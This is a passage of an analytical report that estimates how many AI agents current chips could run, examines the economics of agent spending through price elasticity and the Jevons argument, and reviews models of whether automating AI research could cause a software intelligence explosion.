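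At that rate, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run 86 million agents, while the same number of H200s could run 2.1 million. This gap is much larger than the difference in the chips' speeds. Epoch AI counts a Blackwell GPU in a large rack as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one, so the GB300 supports 23 agents per H100-equivalent and the H200 supports 1.4. OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference could therefore run from 1.2 million to 20 million such agents, depending on the chips used.

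The same test gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only the power drawn by the GPU and its memory. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 2.2 kilowatts per GB300 for all the computing equipment, including servers and networking, a megawatt supports about 26,000 agents. Cooling would lower that further.

Long records reduce the number sharply. Epoch AI modelled how many output tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could have generated at the end of 2025 with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It calibrated the model against 111 real test runs and required at least 35 tokens a second per user. Dividing its totals by 35 gives the number of sessions that could run at once:

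| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The last row is closest to the long sessions in agents' usage records, where a typical request can contain 88,000 tokens or more. Its estimate is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, while agents reuse most of their input. This reuse and differences between the models may partly explain why the DeepSeek test implies so many more agents on fewer chips.

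### Hundreds of millions of agents by 2027

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits the production of AI chips. It uses projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs manufacturers could build, then multiplies that by the number of agents each GPU could run.

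By one estimate, existing chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, and the range corresponds to 33 to 167 million agents.

With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many as with the best models. Li and Bye calculated this figure from their central assumption about hardware, so a larger supply of chips would raise it, although Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. If Li and Bye used the measured 57.5 agents per GPU, they assumed about 33 million GPUs, each of which could run only one to five agents using the best models.

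These totals assume that all of the hardware runs agents. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computation serves paying customers. If the same share ran agents, they would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so whether agents would work more hours than they do depends on how much of the computation goes to other uses. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips idle past 2027.

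### Is an agent a worker?

Hours are a weak measure of work because agents run at different speeds and waste different amounts of effort. An agent writing 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 12.6 people by the thinking-speed definition and of 0.4 to 3.8 people by METR's tasks. Li and Bye's figure of 4.2 people per agent is above the METR range, at least at this speed.

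A provider can also run fewer agents at a higher speed by reducing the batch size. A million fast agents could finish an urgent project sooner than 5 million slow ones, even if the slow ones produced more in total. Faster chips won't help much if agents spend much of their time waiting for tests to run or people to reply.

More importantly, the estimates only count capacity on tasks agents can do. Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers couldn't do the jobs of 7 million employees. A job includes tasks the model fails no matter how many tokens or copies the company pays for. Retries also reduce the count. If half of all attempts fail and use as much compute as successes, the reworked OpenAI figure drops from 13 million workers to 6.5 million.

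If checking a result takes a tenth of the time a person would need to produce it, checking the output of 6.5 million digital workers would take 650,000 people working full-time.

### What else the chips are for

Most of the world's AI chips weren't running the leading developers' models at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation:

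| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If each of the five companies had used half its capacity for inference, together they could have run about 45 million workers at Epoch AI's original exchange rate. This estimate is very rough because their models cost different amounts to run, and Anthropic spent more than half its computing budget on research and training in 2025.

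Much of the remaining capacity belongs to businesses with other uses for it. Meta probably uses about half its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and about half of Google's go to its cloud division. Other chips generate images and video or run biology and robotics models. Agents could displace some of these uses if they earned more per chip, but recommendation systems would be hard to displace because they support Meta's advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year.

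Agents also compete with chatbots for inference chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 calculation, ChatGPT messages accounted for 16 of the 20 trillion tokens a day, so running 7 million workers would have meant turning away most of OpenAI's users. By August 2026, however, long agent sessions made up most of the traffic on chips serving customers, according to Quilici and colleagues.

Some reports count the agents already in use rather than the number that existing chips could run. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. This count presumably covers agents that businesses and people have set up, each of which may sit idle for most of the day or handle hundreds of conversations at once. Growth to 197 million by 2030 would be about 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth in chip sales, but converting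 the number of agents into a number of chips would require knowing how much each agent runs.

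## Economic models: what cheaper agents do to spending and to AI research

The number of agents running depends on both the supply of chips and how much work people want to buy at the going price. Economists measure how demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves for the general case that a lower price raises total spending if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if below 1.

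If the elasticity stays constant, a tenfold price fall multiplies purchases by 10 to the power of the elasticity. Suppose a company buys 1,000 tasks a month from agents at $1 each, and the price drops to 10 cents:

| Elasticity | Tasks bought at $0.10 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | $320 |
| 0.8 | 6,300 | $630 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1.1 | 12,600 | $1,260 |
| 1.5 | 31,600 | $3,160 |
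| 2 | 100,000 | $10,000 |

### The Jevons argument

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase Britain's consumption of it. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024). Litowitz and colleagues apply the argument to tokens. Watt's steam engine made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it, and they think DeepSeek's cheap models made tokens worth using in 2025 for bulk document processing and continuous code generation. They say that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which implies an elasticity above 1, but they don't measure the elasticity.

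The effect on computation depends on why the price fell. If better algorithms cut the FLOP per task tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, agents do 3.2 times as many tasks using 68% less computation in total. If chips get ten times cheaper instead, each task needs as many FLOP as before, so total computation rises 3.2-fold even though spending falls. Jevons's paradox concerns the first case and occurs only if the elasticity is above 1.

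*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) sets out conditions for such an effect when machines evaluate work, and they apply to agents too. There must be many tasks that people would want done at a lower price, and other costs must not dominate. The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a task takes $7.20 of computation and $24 of a person's time to check the result. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the full cost falls only from $31.20 to $24.72. Even if demand has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the full cost, the number of tasks rises by 59%, and spending on computation falls by 84%.

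Cheaper tokens can also increase the computation used on each task. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that users will want deeper reasoning as tokens get cheaper, and it counts the expected cost of errors as part of the cost of an agent's action. If an error costs $500 and happens 5% of the time, it adds $25 to the average task. If extra checking by the model halved the error rate, it would be worth up to $12.50 a task, far more than the original computation cost. Spending on agents could therefore rise for a reason that didn't apply to coal, provided the extra tokens prevent errors.

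Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to measure the elasticity using OpenRouter, where several hosts sell the same open-weight model at different prices. They found that a host sold about 1.11% more tokens for each 1% cut in its price, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could be below 1. A host that cuts its price also takes customers from other hosts, which adds nothing to total demand, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

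The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to find uses for agents. The growth in token use among Ramp's customers would imply an elasticity of almost 4 if falling prices were the only cause. But the models also improved, which alone would have raised demand. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the average price of input tokens stayed near $1 per million during 2025, while the median ability score of the models people used rose by almost half. Buyers seem to have used much of the gain to get better models instead of lower bills.

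Simple elasticity calculations also assume that suppliers can meet any demand at a constant cost. During a chip shortage, better algorithms can either raise or lower chip rents, depending on the elasticity of demand. If the number of chips is fixed, all of them are busy, and the FLOP needed per task falls to a third, the chips can do three times as many tasks. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price per task must fall by 52% for buyers to want that many, and chip rents rise by 44%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price must fall by 89%, and rents fall by two thirds.

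### Why agents can be worth much more than they cost

Agents may be worth a great deal even if companies spend little on them. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) shows why with a short derivation. Let V be the value a company gets from agents and E its spending on them, with V = f(E). To maximize V − E, the company should keep spending until another dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of value, which is the point where the slope f′(E) equals 1.

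The elasticity of returns is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%:

**elasticity of returns = f′(E) × E ÷ V**

Since the slope is 1 at the best level of spending, this simplifies to:

**elasticity of returns = spending ÷ value**

Suppose a company gets $1 million of value from agents, with an elasticity of returns of 0.1, and another $1 million from its staff, with an elasticity of 0.5. It should spend $100,000 on the agents and $500,000 on the staff, so the agents produce half the total value for a sixth of the total spending.

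Cunningham expects agents to have the lower elasticity. Today, an agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, so the first dollars solve many problems and further spending achieves little. METR's speedrun test fits this pattern, since the agents mostly ran out of good ideas before matching what a person could achieve with $10,000.

The same pattern weakens the Jevons argument. Suppose a model can solve only 1,000 of a company's problems, for $1 each, and every solution is worth $100. The company spends $1,000 and gets $100,000 of value. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the company spends $100 for the same value. Its spending would recover only if a more capable model could solve more of the problems, or if cheaper computation created new problems worth solving.

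Cunningham's derivation assumes that the value of agents' work and the value of people's work can simply be added together. When a person has to check an agent's work before anyone can use it, there is no clear way to divide the value between them. The result also holds only if companies spend the right amount, which is doubtful where they cap token budgets or reward employees for using more tokens. Still, the derivation is a good reason not to judge agents' contribution to an AI company's research by their share of its budget.

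### Can small budgets catch up?

Diminishing returns also underlie the argument that cheap computation will narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues start from a scaling law for a model trained with C FLOP:

**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)**

Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above the fixed 1.7, so each one helps less than the last.

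They compare a developer who always has $1,000 to spend on training with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Putting their growth rates into the equation, with 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at the start, gives these gaps:

| Years since the start | Larger developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
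| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The larger developer's advantage peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks even though its budget keeps growing faster than the smaller developer's.

People who only run models catch up faster in this analysis. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model a user can run for a fixed amount of money per token grows ninefold each year. A model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation to train, so the user can soon run a model at the level of the best ones. But the calculation only covers models that answer directly, without the long chains of reasoning that have made the best models more expensive to run.

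The paper's evidence is mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro test scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a stand-in for training budget, the gap stayed the same or widened.

Models with a small gap in loss can also differ greatly in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues find that the larger developer keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. If one mistake ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only 13%. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement learning or from their own synthetic data, because these models aren't just learning to match a fixed body of human text. Developers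 now rely heavily on such training for agents.

Buyers' choices are a better test of whether extra ability still matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in its first year. Newer models from rival developers take four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explains almost none of the loss. If extra ability no longer mattered, buyers would have had little reason to switch.

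However, the speed at which a frontier model loses share varies widely by use. Its share halves in about nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but doesn't fall for translation. Income falls less than share because the market grows about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. The median frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at first.

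Most buyers don't use the best model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on Demirer and colleagues' ability scale, but about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may not be typical. The market-data company YipitData reports that they moved quickly to cheaper models in early 2026, while large businesses still preferred frontier models.

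The "Meek Models" argument therefore fits translation well but programming badly. It may apply to agents once many models can do their work easily, but so far programming customers have kept moving to newer models. The argument also covers only model quality, so it leaves out the advantage of being able to afford more chips and run more copies.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Agents also work on AI research, which can make agents cheaper to run, so more of them can do research. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

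Their simplest model assumes that AI systems can already do all of AI research. Every system is equally good and writes one paper a month. The papers don't make the systems any cleverer, but they reduce the computation each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the one before. The table shows what happens when the number of papers needed triples each time and when it grows by half:

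| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Time taken | Papers needed (growing by half) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress slows if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it takes fewer than twice as many. In the accelerating case, the arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings within eight months, though physical limits would stop the process well before then.

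Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research by how many times software improves twofold when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1. They estimate returns of about 1 to 4 from past progress in several areas of computing, then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because the researchers behind that progress had more chips each year. Returns below 1 could still bring rapid change. If returns were 0.7 and the first twofold improvement in software took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

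The cost of running the first such systems matters too. If a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Why cheaper agents aren't enough

Tadepalli objects to treating researchers as interchangeable because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides research into many tasks. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the output per unit of computation on those tasks.

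Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of work the company's chips can supply, counted in researchers. The model puts two limits on research output:

**output ≤ L + X**

**output ≤ L ÷ (1 − capability)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. When σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61.

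If AI can do half the tasks at a company with 1,000 researchers, even unlimited computation raises output only to that of 5,900 researchers, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 366,000. But if the company's chips can supply the work of only 4,000 researchers, output can't exceed that of 5,000, whatever share of the tasks AI can do, because greater capability only spreads the same computation over more tasks.

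Acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, both of which must be above 1:

**efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input**

**capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research input)**

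The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles, calculated by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress to get growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and measures research input by the growth in research staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The logarithmic rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07.

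Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows how far AI has automated each research task. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 task categories but published only totals. Tadepalli instead combines METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with data on how much working time goes into tasks of each length. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Because the model holds chips fixed, it includes only the 46% of horizon growth that Tadepalli attributes to better software.

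To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Slow efficiency progress alone prevented acceleration in 37% of simulations, and slow capability progress alone did so in 7%. In another 7%, both were too slow. The other 49% accelerated, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

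The capability result is based on limited data, because only 15 of the tasks used to estimate the distribution took people more than four hours. But even if more work on one task couldn't make up at all for less work on another (σ = 0), the central estimate would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above 1.

### The rate that matters most

Efficiency has almost no such margin. Research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency must grow at least as fast for acceleration to occur. Training experiments best support a range of 2- to 3-fold a year, which includes that threshold. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those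 with the fastest fifth.

Taken separately, Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency progress give returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest return comes from the estimate that counts only innovations that save the same proportion of computation at any scale. That estimate may be the most relevant to a world with a fixed stock of chips, even though it looks like an outlier, because developers there couldn't keep training at larger scales. Eth and Davidson raise a similar concern, that past researchers may have found easy improvements each time more computation became available.

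The result also depends on what counts as research input. Including computation for experiments raises the yearly growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15 on the logarithmic scale, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. Using the 23% yearly growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector would raise the returns to about 4.4. Changing the measure alone can therefore change whether the model predicts acceleration.

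The central estimate of 1.07 is near the bottom of Eth and Davidson's original range of 1 to 4, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Eth and Davidson count new abilities as extra software progress, so in their estimate, unlike in Tadepalli's model, rapid capability gains can make up for slow efficiency gains.

The models also describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson start after AI has automated all research, while Tadepalli's model can't describe full automation because it always leaves some tasks that only humans can do. Tadepalli's model also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, which could understate the AI's effect.

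### Experiments and the supply of chips

In Tadepalli's model, chips run only AI researchers. In practice, researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and experiments made up most of the cost in METR's speedrun test. If experiments are the bottleneck, cheaper agents would mostly produce more ideas waiting to be tested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace research computation. When they counted all research computation, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers without extra chips add almost nothing. The two estimates support opposite conclusions about whether a lack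 of computation would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson think researchers could get around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Training each new generation of models also takes months, but developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. These replies are plausible, but small experiments might not reveal the improvements that matter only in large models.

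In practice, the number of chips would change, and AI would affect more than AI research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a wider loop in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads fast enough. But extra income can't add AI researchers or experiments until it has bought working chips, and in 2026 shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity were slowing the supply of chips.
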